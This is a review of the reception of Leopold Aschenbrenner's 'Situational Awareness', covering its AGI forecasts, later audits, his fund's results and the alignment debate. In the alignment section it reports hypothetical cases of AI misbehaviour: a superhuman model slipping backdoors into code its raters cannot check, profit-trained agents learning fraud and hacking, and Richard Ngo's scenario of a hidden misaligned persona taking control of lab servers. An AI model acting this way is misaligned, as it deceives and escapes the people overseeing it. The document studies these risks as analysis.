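# Reception and Critiques of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead"

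## What the essay argued and how readers first took it

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays on where artificial intelligence was heading and what the United States should do about it. Its central forecast was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, was plausible by 2027. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, to follow by the end of the decade, and he expected the US government to take charge of building it. The title refers to an understanding of how fast AI is advancing, which Aschenbrenner thought at most several hundred people had, most of them AI lab staff or others living in San Francisco.

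Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to make AI systems do what people intend even when the systems are much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, alleging that he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. He also says OpenAI told him that a major reason for the firing was his memo to the board, which warned that the company's defences against foreign espionage were too weak. OpenAI denies that the memo played any part. When the essay came out, he was starting an investment firm focused on AGI.

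### The chain of premises

The argument runs through seven claims.

1. **Scaling gives AGI by about 2027.** Developers train models on ever more computing power with ever better algorithms, and models improve predictably with both. Extend the trends and the chatbot of 2023 becomes a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a firm can give a job as it would a remote employee, with little change to how the firm works.
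2. **AI then automates AI research.** A company with one automated researcher can run millions of copies. Progress that would have taken human researchers a decade takes a year or less. This is the intelligence explosion, a term Aschenbrenner takes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who used it in 1965.
3. **Alignment is solvable, with effort and a margin of safety.** Nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can work it out, but that a rapid intelligence explosion would leave them little time, so whoever leads needs enough of a lead to spend some of it on safety.
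4. **The United States must build the power and the data centres at home.** On trend, the largest training cluster of about 2030 would cost over $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of current US electricity production. Aschenbrenner reckons that some 1,200 new gas wells and $100 billion of gas-fired plants could supply it. He would like more chip factories in America too, but considers them less critical than the data centres, since whoever hosts the data centre has physical control of the AGI.
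5. **The labs leak secrets.** In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* Aschenbrenner complains that AI companies measure their security against that of tech startups, when they should measure it against defence projects. He worries about the theft of finished models, and more immediately about the algorithmic ideas that will go into AGI.
6. **A lead over China decides the world order.** Superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to overpower all others. Even a small head start could settle the matter.
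7. **The government takes over.** Washington will wake up to all this and by 2027 or 2028 will have some form of state-led effort to build superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner calls The Project.

### Counting the OOMs

Most of the essay's numbers support its forecast of AGI. Aschenbrenner measures growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold change, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year for a decade and a half. Algorithms had improved at about the same rate, so each year's methods needed roughly a third of the compute to match the previous year's performance. Because OOMs are logarithmic, he adds the two rates to get growth in "effective compute" of about 1 OOM a year. Over four years, that is 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000.

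The essay's own total for the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is higher.

| | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to end of 2027, essay's estimate | Same four years at the trend rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 | 2 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 | 4 OOMs |
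| Unhobbling | base model to chatbot | chatbot to agent | no figure |

The best guess of 5 OOMs is a factor of 100,000, ten times the 4 OOMs that the trend rates yield. The difference matters because Aschenbrenner claims that the world should expect another leap as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to the leap from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. That leap took at least 4.5 OOMs, which 5 would match but 4 would not. Either of two figures in the essay could make up the difference. Compute might grow by 3 OOMs rather than 2, which would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more. Aschenbrenner calls this plausible by the end of 2027, though his table of clusters places it at about 2028. Or the count could start in 2022, when OpenAI says it finished GPT-4's main training, which would give five years of growth instead of four.

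These totals leave out what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling": gains from letting a trained model use abilities it already has. For example, a model does much better on a maths problem when it can work step by step than when it must answer immediately. Unhobbling also includes tools, longer memory and software that lets a model plan and check its work. Aschenbrenner gives figures for some of these gains. On maths problems, step-by-step reasoning was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute, and a survey by the research group Epoch AI found that several such techniques were worth increases of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks. On a set of agent tasks from the evaluator METR, the same underlying GPT-4 model went from 5% to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. But he gives no total for unhobbling, because he finds it hard to measure on the same scale as compute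 and algorithms, and says only that its gains are roughly similar in size. Anyone auditing the forecast's dated claims against later data can therefore use his numbers for compute and algorithms, but must supply their own number for unhobbling or judge it by what the models can do.

The largest unhobbling he foresaw was giving models more time to think. He wrote that a model in 2024 could make coherent use of a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to several months and require 4 OOMs more computing at the moment of use. By analogy with an experiment on the board game Hex, he guessed that this might equal 3 OOMs of extra training. If the analogy holds, this gain, which his official total leaves out, could add up to more than half of that total. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the error bars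 on the whole exercise are wide, since developers were running out of internet text to train on and progress could stall as a result.

### From AGI to superintelligence

To argue for an intelligence explosion, Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers AI companies could run by 2027. He assumes the companies will have tens of millions of high-end chips by then, each costing about a dollar an hour to run. At 2024 prices a dollar bought some 33,000 tokens, so the chips together would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that is the output of nearly 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments would leave 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers a leading lab had.

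Aschenbrenner assumes that this millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. Ten years of algorithmic progress, at 0.5 OOMs a year, would then take one year and add 5 OOMs on top of AGI. He assumes no more than this because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and automated researchers would have no more of it than the humans had. He considers this the most important bottleneck and reports the best version of the objection he had heard, from his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury argues that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier because they lack compute, and that a hundred million more researchers would lack it too. Aschenbrenner replies that few of the academics worked on large language models, that they do not know what the labs know, and that automated researchers would waste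 far fewer experiments on bugs and bad guesses.

He also considers whether ideas will run out faster than the machines can find them. By his estimate, algorithms became 100 times more efficient over four years while the research staff of a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would let a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, and only ten times as many would be needed to find the next hundredfold gain, so the process could sustain itself. This calculation attributes all of the progress to the researchers. But on the essay's own trend, the labs' computing power also grew about a hundredfold over the same four years, and it would grow much less during an intelligence explosion that lasts a year. Aschenbrenner's partial answer is that every gain in efficiency also lets a lab do more with the computers it already has. He also holds that the one-time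 jump in research effort would produce several orders of magnitude of progress even if the process did not sustain itself.

Aschenbrenner's more cautious version spreads the change over a few years. In 2026 or 2027, AI systems would do much of an engineer's job and speed up research 1.5 to 2 times. A year later, they would handle more than 90% of the work and triple the pace. The tenfold acceleration would come in 2028 or 2029.

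### First readers

Scott Aaronson (2024), a computer scientist who knew Aschenbrenner from the Superalignment team, praised the essay within days in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*, calling it "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". He was struck that Aschenbrenner treated AI as a national security story, like the birth of nuclear weapons, while others were treating it as a business story, like the personal computer or the internet. International relations scholars call this move securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies extraordinary measures. Aaronson did not vouch for the dates and said he had no idea how the predictions would look in 2030.

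Aaronson's readers raised many of the objections that critics later developed at length. One wrote that since nobody can yet align a superintelligence, a race with China is about the worst thing to start. Aaronson granted that Aschenbrenner had only weak rebuttals to this, but thought it plausible that AI in the hands of bad actors would become dangerous decades before AI that acts on its own. Another reader saw a conflict between the technical and political chapters, and asked what it would mean for the free world to prevail if AI systems will soon be running the world. The essay's answer depends on alignment, because a country can win with superintelligence only if the superintelligence does what the country wants.

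The press was more guarded. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, listed ten takeaways and called the essay a useful synthesis of what people in Silicon Valley were saying. It added that Aschenbrenner had a financial interest as an AI investor, and that most experts did not expect AGI to come from the language models of the time. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also pointed to his investment fund and judged the 2027 date for AGI too optimistic. His financial interest is a reason to check the essay's numbers, but it is not evidence that any particular number is wrong.

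### Which premises carry the rest

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave the most thorough early reading in three long posts on Aschenbrenner in June 2024. One collected quotations from the essay and another went through a podcast interview. The last, *The Leopold Model: Analysis and Reactions*, broke the argument into about forty claims in five categories: capabilities, alignment, electrical power and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and national security. For each category, Mowshowitz asked what would be left of the argument if those claims were false.

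Nearly all of the essay's argument depends on its forecast of AI capabilities. If AI does not soon start to speed up its own development, nobody will need a trillion-dollar cluster, a lead of a few months will not be decisive, and no government will start The Project. Mowshowitz thought that reaching this point in 2029 instead of 2027 would change almost nothing. He gave an 85% chance that inputs such as spending on compute would keep growing, but only about a 50% chance that they would turn into capabilities in the way Aschenbrenner expects. Some of the essay's advice would hold even if the forecast were completely wrong, because the labs' security was too poor for ordinary purposes and America needed more power plants and faster permits anyway.

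If instead the forecast is right and alignment is much harder than Aschenbrenner believes, the plan ends in catastrophe by default. Someone builds superintelligence because they believe the problem is solved or because the alternative looks worse, and people lose control of the future. The hopeful cases are those in which enough people see the danger and stop. Mowshowitz saw one advantage of The Project here, which is that fewer players would have to agree. He also noted that racing to gain extra time for safety helps only in a narrow range of cases. If alignment turns out not to need extra time at the end, the race has added risk for nothing, and if the extra time is too short, everyone loses anyway.

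Electric power matters because it is where China most plausibly has an edge. America had better labs and chips, so unless electricity was the limiting factor, it would probably keep its lead even if China stole many of its secrets. Mowshowitz mostly accepted the essay's case on power. He thought a $100 billion cluster was close to certain and gave a $1 trillion one about a 40% chance by 2030.

He agreed with Aschenbrenner almost entirely on cybersecurity, but the larger argument does not depend on it. If the labs were secretly well defended, the American lead would be safer and the government would have less reason to hurry, while the rest of the argument would stay the same. The case for improving security also holds without the essay's other premises.

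Of the categories, national security has the most separate parts that can fail. If superintelligence does not give a decisive advantage, there is no need to race. If China is not really competitive, there is more time for safety, and if the two governments can reach a workable deal, the case for this version of The Project no longer holds. If officials stay oblivious, The Project never starts, whether or not it should. Doubts about how bad a Chinese victory would be change what America should do but hardly change what it will do, because its leaders will not share them. Mowshowitz complained that the essay often conflates what should happen with what will happen, so that a prediction that the government will take over reads as an argument that it should.

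Aschenbrenner reviewed a draft of the post, and in the exchange Mowshowitz found their views much closer than he had realised. Aschenbrenner thought a close race, between countries or companies, would almost certainly end badly, and he rejected the reading, easily taken from the essay, that the race is inevitable and America should do everything in its power to win it. He saw some form of nationalisation, with security to match, as the only way to avoid a close race, and wanted to use the resulting lead to make the transition safer and to negotiate from strength. The two still disagreed about how hard alignment is and whether any better alternative exists.

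## The forecast of AGI by 2027: objections and record

Critics in 2024 mostly disputed the inference that more computing power would lead to an automated AI researcher. Many began with Aschenbrenner's comparison of models to people of different ages, in which he expects the next jump to produce an expert. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) objected that models and people are good at different things. A single scale hides the gaps that keep a model from doing a whole job. Few teenagers could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, as GPT-4 could, but almost none would invent court cases for a legal brief.

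A self-described AI pessimist on the Effective Altruism Forum pressed the objection about learning. A preschooler learns to use tools, play sports and socialise all at once, and may eventually learn enough to become a researcher. GPT-2, which Aschenbrenner's scale equates with a preschooler, could not do this. Aschenbrenner argued that the models mostly have the raw intelligence already but are hobbled. The critic replied that this lets him attribute any failure to hobbling. That is a fair criticism of the scale, but it weakens the forecast less, because the forecast specifies a job and a year and can therefore turn out wrong.

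In his 2024 review of the essay, Peter McCluskey thought the comparison might overstate GPT-4's capacity for long-term planning by about five orders of magnitude, roughly the ratio of a year to five minutes. He found the comparison reasonable on other measures. He had expected weak planning to delay automated researchers a little past 2028, but was less sure after reading the essay, because AI systems could speed up research without doing every part of it. Mowshowitz also thought the metaphor was worse than Aschenbrenner did, but that it had a decent chance of being roughly right.

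The evaluator METR measures AI capability without comparing models to people of different ages. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach about 350 hours, or two months of full-time work, by the end of 2027. A 50% success rate is too low for an unsupervised employee, and METR can check the answers to these tasks, whereas much research has no answers that can be checked this way. Still, going from five minutes to 27 hours would close half of the gap McCluskey saw, measured in orders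 of magnitude.

### Data, reasoning and adoption

Kannegieter also expected the trend to run into limits, the most concrete being data. Analysts he cites thought high-quality public text could run out around 2028. Copyright suits might remove some of it sooner, and a web full of AI-written pages would make poorer training material. Much expertise is also never written down, which matters for a forecast about research. Aschenbrenner had written that insiders were optimistic about synthetic data and other new methods. Kannegieter called this optimism faith that someone would find a solution. McCluskey sided mostly with Aschenbrenner. He thought the labs had used up the cheap data and would have to pay for more, and he expected them to run short of compute first.

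Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and earns a reward for right answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used it to raise its R1-Zero model's first-try score on AIME, a school maths competition, from 15.6% to 71% with no extra pretraining. This method avoids the shortage of text, but it works best where the reward is clear. Kannegieter had pointed out that Go has a winner and a loser, while most tasks have no such criterion. His objection now applies more narrowly, to the parts of research where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

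His statement that language models cannot reason has held up much less well. As evidence he cited GPT-4's accuracy of under 10% on five-digit arithmetic, and a best score of 43% on the ARC puzzles, where people average 84%. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), a look back at the essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, calls this the biggest surprise. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Claude 3 Opus had scored 60% when Aschenbrenner predicted that models would master the benchmark within a generation or two.

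The AGI Friday reviewer asked whether Aschenbrenner would be right if the jump to AGI arrived on time but came entirely from unhobbling. GPT-4.5, a bigger base model, was underwhelming, while the reasoning model o3 seemed a leap at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In that case he would be right about the date but less right about the reason, because his case for 2027 rests on trends in compute and algorithms with years of data behind them, and he has no such trend for unhobbling.

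Kannegieter also compared the essay's forecast with a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by about 2060. Forecasters' estimates have since moved much closer to Aschenbrenner's. In February 2026 the forecasting community Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to the *Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026), a review of the essay's predictions.

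Even if the models get good enough, firms may be slow to adopt them. The policy researcher David Manheim thought Aschenbrenner underrated this, and expected waves of bankruptcies as quick adopters displaced slow ones. Mowshowitz answered that slow adoption elsewhere hardly matters as long as the AI labs use drop-in workers, since a grocery store that chooses not to cut its costs won't delay an intelligence explosion. Manheim agreed that slow adoption would not affect the pace of AI, and said his point was about when the world would notice. If abilities run well ahead of their economic effects, governments will notice the change late, and the proposals in the essay's later chapters depend on a government that has noticed it.

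Adoption of AI agents inside the labs has been very fast. Xiaojing's Tencent article *The "AI stock god" whose fund blew up wrote a 167-page letter* (2026) summarises a letter that Aschenbrenner sent to his fund's investors on 24 November 2026. According to the letter, AI agents at Anthropic do 19 hours of work for each hour by a human researcher, and each engineer delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. At OpenAI, the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays rose from 0.7 in May 2025 to about 8. Huxiu's *SALP's Letter 5 and Feng Ji's long essay appear in the same week* (2026) points out that most of these numbers come from the companies themselves.

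### Whether an intelligence explosion would run short of chips

Aschenbrenner predicts an intelligence explosion because he expects a hundred million automated researchers to make algorithms improve ten times as fast. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the headcount rests on an uncited guess that people think at 100 tokens a minute. The guess matters little, since ten million researchers would remain even if human thought were worth ten times as many tokens. James Bradbury's more important objection is that all those researchers would share the chips that the human staff already had.

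As part of his reply, Aschenbrenner cites informal evidence from colleagues at AI labs, who agreed that researchers could realistically reduce compute use by a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects by wasting fewer experiments. But a lab can make that saving only once. McCluskey found one year of tenfold algorithmic progress plausible and expected hardware to determine the pace after that. He thought Aschenbrenner had not addressed how much faster a smarter AI could produce more chips.

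According to Xiaojing's summary, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that by October 2026 capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with AI assistance responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If the speed-up is divided proportionally, AI alone had raised the pace about 1.7 times. This estimate is in line with the essay's more cautious scenario, in which AI speeds up research 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. Yet the pace of progress had less than doubled while the amount of code had grown 45-fold. Scarce chips could explain the gap, or writing code may never have been the slow part of research. The estimate does not show which explanation is right.

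In the letter, Aschenbrenner expects 2027 to bring roughly three years of progress at the 2024 rate, with a range of two to six. Ifeng's *The "AI stock god's" 167-page investor letter sets off Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that he expects Claude to fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, and superhuman AI researchers to arrive by the end of the year. He concedes that he assumed the curve behind the automation forecast and has not fitted it to data. He expects AI to help design chips and robots to help build data centres from 2028, which offers an answer to McCluskey's question but is so far only a prediction.

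### The audits

Nathan Delisle made the first numerical audit of the essay in June 2025, turning its growth rates into curves and comparing them with public data. The curve for training compute starts at GPT-4 in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and rises by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. By May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 came out, the curve had reached 2.6 × 10²⁶. Delisle's speculative estimate for the model is 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is 57% of the trend value, or 0.24 OOM below it.

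| Measure | Essay's trend for mid-2025 | Delisle's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 OOM a year since GPT-4 | several models 0.2–0.5 OOM below trend, Grok 3 about 0.4 above |
| Algorithms | 0.5 OOM a year | about 0.55, plausibly 0.2–0.8 |
| AI investment | about $300 billion a year | about $320 billion planned by four US companies, not all for AI |
| AI chips made in 2025 | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
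| Largest training cluster | about 300,000 chips, 0.3 GW | 100,000–150,000 chips, about 0.15 GW |
| AI's share of US electricity | about 3% | 2.3–2.9% |
| Annual AI revenue of a leading company | $10 billion by early 2025 | $13 billion at Microsoft |

Delisle concluded that the evidence roughly supported the essay's pace. Revenue had passed the first checkpoint, but was growing too slowly to make the next, $20–40 billion by the end of 2025, certain. For unhobbling, Delisle guessed a rate of 0.56 OOM a year, using a method Delisle called unrigorous.

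Some of the other figures are less certain than they look. The electricity share includes capacity that companies had contracted for but not finished building. The rate for algorithms comes from multiplying published efficiency gains from better optimisers, model designs and data. The total, 3.5 to 10 times, is then spread over 15 months, but 27 months passed between GPT-4's release and the audit. Spread over 27 months, the same gains come to 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year, which is below the essay's rate.

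AI did much of the work in two of the later reviews. Jamie Harris had Claude check the essay's claims against evidence up to March 2026 and had Gemini criticise the results, so the substantive analysis is Claude's. In that analysis, the essay's clearest miss was on revenue. The essay forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the most generous figure available by March was $60 billion. One reader thought it harsh to mark down a forecast that was off by less than a factor of two with three months to go.

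The *Two-Year Scorecard* discloses that more than 30% of its text is probably AI-generated and that Claude assisted substantially with the research. It rates three forecasts as on track: models that outpace many college graduates, the growth of effective compute, and investment, which it puts ahead of schedule. Its grade for effective compute relies on Delisle, so it does not independently confirm Delisle's assessment. Its only failing grade is for the forecast about open models. As of June 2026, it graded AGI by 2027 as still open, because nobody had shown an AI doing research from start to finish on its own. It will change that grade to "wrong" if no system has automated a meaningful fraction of AI research engineering by January 2028, but it has not yet defined "meaningful".

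In a May 2026 review, Dubach assessed more specific predictions. Aschenbrenner described models that would think for a long time before answering, and OpenAI released the first of them, o1, some months later. He also expected power, more than chips, to limit the American buildout, and natural gas to supply that power. Meta has since ordered ten gas plants for a single site. Dubach thinks most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts have come true or are on course, a far higher share than of the political ones. He adds that a careful reader of industry analysts could have worked out most of them, and that the new part was committing to a dated story in which they all build on one another.

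The two measures that lagged in these reviews have mostly caught up. The essay's trend implied a 1 GW cluster in 2026. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates the capacity of the largest operating data centre, Colossus 2, at 946 MW. That is about 5% short, compared with a shortfall of half in Delisle's audit. However, a data centre of this size may not devote all its power to one training run.

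Revenue missed the essay's date for reaching $100 billion, but by less than seemed likely in the spring. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $1 billion in early 2025, about $20 billion in spring 2026 and $81 billion in October, according to the *Scorecard* and figures from Aschenbrenner's letter that Ifeng reports. At its growth rate since spring, it would pass $100 billion around the end of 2026, about five months late. The essay had expected one of the established tech giants to get there first.

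### The forecaster's stake

Because Aschenbrenner had a new investment firm, some readers in 2024 concluded that he was promoting his own investments. Others replied that someone who believed the forecast would naturally put money on it. He says he also gave up nearly $1 million in OpenAI equity rather than agree not to criticise the company. Dubach grants that Aschenbrenner may be sincere but still sees a conflict of interest, because policies the essay recommends would raise the price of assets the fund might own, such as shares in power companies. Essayists don't have to disclose such positions, though financial analysts normally do.

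The bets did extremely well for a time. Sharon Goldman's Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner (2025) put the fund, also called Situational Awareness, at $1.5 billion in October 2025. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) lists returns of 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of 2025 and 439% for the first half of 2026. The fund peaked at $45 billion.

AI stocks then fell, and in July 2026 the fund lost 67%. Its lenders demanded cash to cover their loans, and it sold most of its public stocks to Citadel, Ken Griffin's firm. Sen and Saini (2026), reporting for Reuters, quote Aschenbrenner's apology to investors: "We let you down this month." A dollar invested at the start of the year had grown to $5.39 by the end of June and was still worth about $1.78 after the crash, but anyone who invested at the end of June had only the loss. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on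 superintelligence in 2028'*, reports a loss of 65% for the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year through September. The fund has stopped borrowing.

These results are weaker evidence about the forecast than either his admirers or his detractors might like. Huxiu puts the fund's leverage at four times, meaning four dollars of assets for each dollar of investors' money. At that ratio, a 17% fall in the assets costs investors about two-thirds of their money. Leverage magnifies gains in the same way, so the 439% gain is no better a measure of foresight than the 67% loss. Timing matters as much, because stock prices depend on what investors already expect and can fall while the thing they expect is happening. An investor without debt could have waited for prices to recover. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* (2026) notes that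 the fund had to sell just before some of its stocks recovered, although the predicted buildout of chips and power was going ahead throughout.

Finance experts made the same distinction. Huxiu reports that the finance professor Aswath Damodaran blamed conviction for the size of the positions and did not fault the bet on AI. In The Free Press' *How to lose 35 billion*, the hedge fund manager Cliff Asness offered a rule: "You never go full Kelly." The Kelly formula gives the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest when the odds are known, so someone who overestimates the odds will bet too much.

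Aschenbrenner has not softened his forecasts since. In the November letter he expects full superintelligence in 2028 and thinks more than 400 companies in the S&P 500 may end up with little value. He also expects the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Ifeng reports that institutional investors mostly expect $120–200 billion from Anthropic by then. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* (2026) reads the letter as a sign that the views of Silicon Valley and Wall Street are diverging. Anthropic is also the fund's largest private holding, up almost fifteenfold since early 2025, so the conflict of interest that readers saw in 2024 now involves a specific company and a specific revenue forecast.

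## Whether superhuman AI can be aligned in time

An intelligence explosion would put people in charge of systems whose work they cannot check. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can learn to control such systems. He starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made chatbots usable. A person rates what the model does, and training makes well-rated behaviour more likely. The method fails once the rater cannot tell good from bad. Aschenbrenner imagines a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. Human raters could not tell whether the code contained a security backdoor, so they could not penalise the system for adding one. He saw early signs of this problem in 2024, when pay for labelling work had risen within a few years from a few dollars to about $100 an hour for the hardest science questions.

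The problem is worse for agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose a developer trains one to run a business and rewards it for the money it makes over a year. Lying, fraud and hacking can make money, so training may reinforce them. Aschenbrenner wants alignment to add "side constraints", such as not lying and not breaking the law. He treats the choice of values as a separate question, because nobody yet knows how to instil any values reliably in a system much smarter than its supervisors.

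### From human raters to automated researchers

In the first stage of Aschenbrenner's two-stage plan, researchers extend present methods to align the "somewhat superhuman" systems that would start the intelligence explosion. He compares this to a smart high-schooler supervising a PhD graduate. Supervising a true superintelligence would be more like a first-grader trying to supervise that graduate.

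Several lines of research might close the smaller gap. Judging work is often easier than producing it. A paper that takes months to write, for example, takes a couple of hours to assess. AI assistants can help a person supervise, such as by pointing to the one suspicious line in a huge program. Models may also extend what they learn from easy cases to hard ones. Aschenbrenner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by having a small model supervise a larger one, and found that the larger model's behaviour generalised across some but not all of the gap between them. Aschenbrenner also hoped for "lie detectors" that read a model's internal state, and for models that reason in plain English that people can follow.

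Aschenbrenner concedes that most of these approaches have limits. Even if judging work is easier than producing it, GPT-3 could not reliably catch GPT-4 misbehaving. AI assistants can help with a million lines of code, but he doubts they would help much if a model invented the equivalent of quantum physics while its supervisors knew only Newtonian physics. He would also be surprised if superintelligence still reasoned in English.

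In the second stage, millions of the aligned systems would do the alignment research for their successors, and labs might have to give this work a large share of their computing power. Aschenbrenner would require extremely high confidence in the alignment methods before each tenfold increase in effective compute. He also wants defences that hold when alignment fails, such as clusters cut off from the internet and trusted weaker models that monitor stronger ones.

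All this takes time, so the plan needs a lead over rivals. In less than a year, systems could advance beyond the range where RLHF works, and the first serious failure might already be a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might have to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead could do so, but he expects that one only two months ahead would keep racing because it would have no time to spare.

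Aschenbrenner had been more critical of this plan a year earlier. In a 2023 post complaining that nobody was on the ball, he counted about 300 alignment researchers against perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and only seven on the OpenAI team working on the core problem. He described the labs' best idea as stretching RLHF as far as it would go, then having minimally aligned AI systems help with the rest at the critical moment. He called it embarrassing that nobody had anything better, and thought this plan should be a fallback. He also feared that nobody would be able to say whether a system was safe enough to release.

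The 2024 plan is recognisably the same as the earlier one, with more research behind it, extra defences and a government to protect the lead. Aschenbrenner still expects a moment when the metrics look acceptable, some warning signs remain and nobody really understands what is going on. He grants in a footnote that muddling through is "in some sense a terrible plan", though it may be the only one available.

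### Where the critics break the chain

In *The Leopold Model*, Mowshowitz disputes the first stage. He denies that judging is easier than producing in the cases that matter most for AGI, partly because a useful judgment must be specific to the output rather than a simple pass or fail. Aschenbrenner's own example gives this some support, since he says that catching fraud in a paper may take longer than a couple of hours. Fraud is the relevant case when the worry is that the author is deceiving the reader. A reviewer can assess an honest paper quickly because the reviewer trusts most of what it reports.

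Another reader, Jules Robins, doubted that methods like RLHF would work even for AGI. Robins pointed out that people also grow up with rewards and punishments, and many still behave badly when they think they can get away with it.

Richard Ngo (2024), a former colleague of Aschenbrenner's at OpenAI, describes in *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios* how the handover to automated researchers could go wrong. He supposes that a lab trains a system that beats the best people at almost all work done on a computer. The system learns a helpful persona, as current assistants do, and, in Mowshowitz's summary, also develops a second, misaligned persona that stays hidden during training. The lab then has the system work on the lab's own code, which gives it access to the servers and many ways to gain control. Ngo presents this as a possibility and gives no probability. The scenario exposes a weak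 point in Aschenbrenner's plan, because automated research is both the first job he has in mind for AGI and one of the jobs with the most access. He proposes defences for this situation but wrote that the labs were not on track to have them.

Steve Newman, who writes the blog *Am I Stronger Yet?*, accepted more of the argument. According to Mowshowitz, Newman thought that anyone who grants the premises should largely grant the conclusion, but he stressed how hard alignment looks under those conditions and doubted anything like a 2030 timeline. His doubt about the timeline makes the alignment problem less severe, because much of Aschenbrenner's fear comes from the speed of the transition, and slower progress would give researchers more chances to find a failure before it did much damage.

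Mowshowitz says that if he or Aschenbrenner changed his mind about how hard alignment is, many of his other conclusions would change too. He gives only a 20% chance that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, even a very hard one, and a 5% chance that side constraints people can understand would be enough for a superintelligence. He puts the chance of solving alignment at about 40% with several extra years and the right attitude, and perhaps 10% with little time. He warns that these numbers are rough and inconsistent with one another. Taken at face value, they imply that a large lead would quadruple the chance of success, but that failure would still be more likely than not.

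The leader must also know when to use its lead time. Mowshowitz points out that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce the dangerous system, and that a developer can probably pause only once. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he worries that too much optimism about alignment could lead to policies that increase the danger they are meant to reduce.

### Bensinger's case for stopping

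Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, agreed with Aschenbrenner in June 2024 that it was probably 5 to 15 years away and that its developers were not serious about the risks. But he argued that controllable superintelligence is a far more speculative idea than superintelligence itself, and that if anyone builds superintelligence on the current path, everyone dies. He could imagine a good outcome if the technology were 50 or 150 years away and researchers fundamentally knew what they were doing. By that standard, a margin of months or even two years is far too small.

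Bensinger compared Aschenbrenner's plan to opening a thirty-digit combination lock in a few years. Researchers would have to make breakthroughs on problems they do not yet understand, and a large bureaucracy would have to act on the results correctly. He thought a ban would be easier for governments, which prohibit things all the time. He wanted the United States to lead an alliance to prohibit smarter-than-human AI, starting with a rule restricting frontier development to a few monitored data centres.

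Aschenbrenner and Bensinger also interpret the record of alignment research differently. Aschenbrenner argued in 2023 that the lack of progress was almost no evidence against solving alignment, because so little effort had gone into it. The same effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4. Bensinger replied to a reader that safety research had moved more slowly than forecasters expected, while capabilities had advanced faster. Slow progress by a few hundred people is little evidence of what a huge effort could achieve. But the plan needs that effort to succeed by a deadline, and the field's repeated failure to meet forecasts gives little reason to expect that it will.

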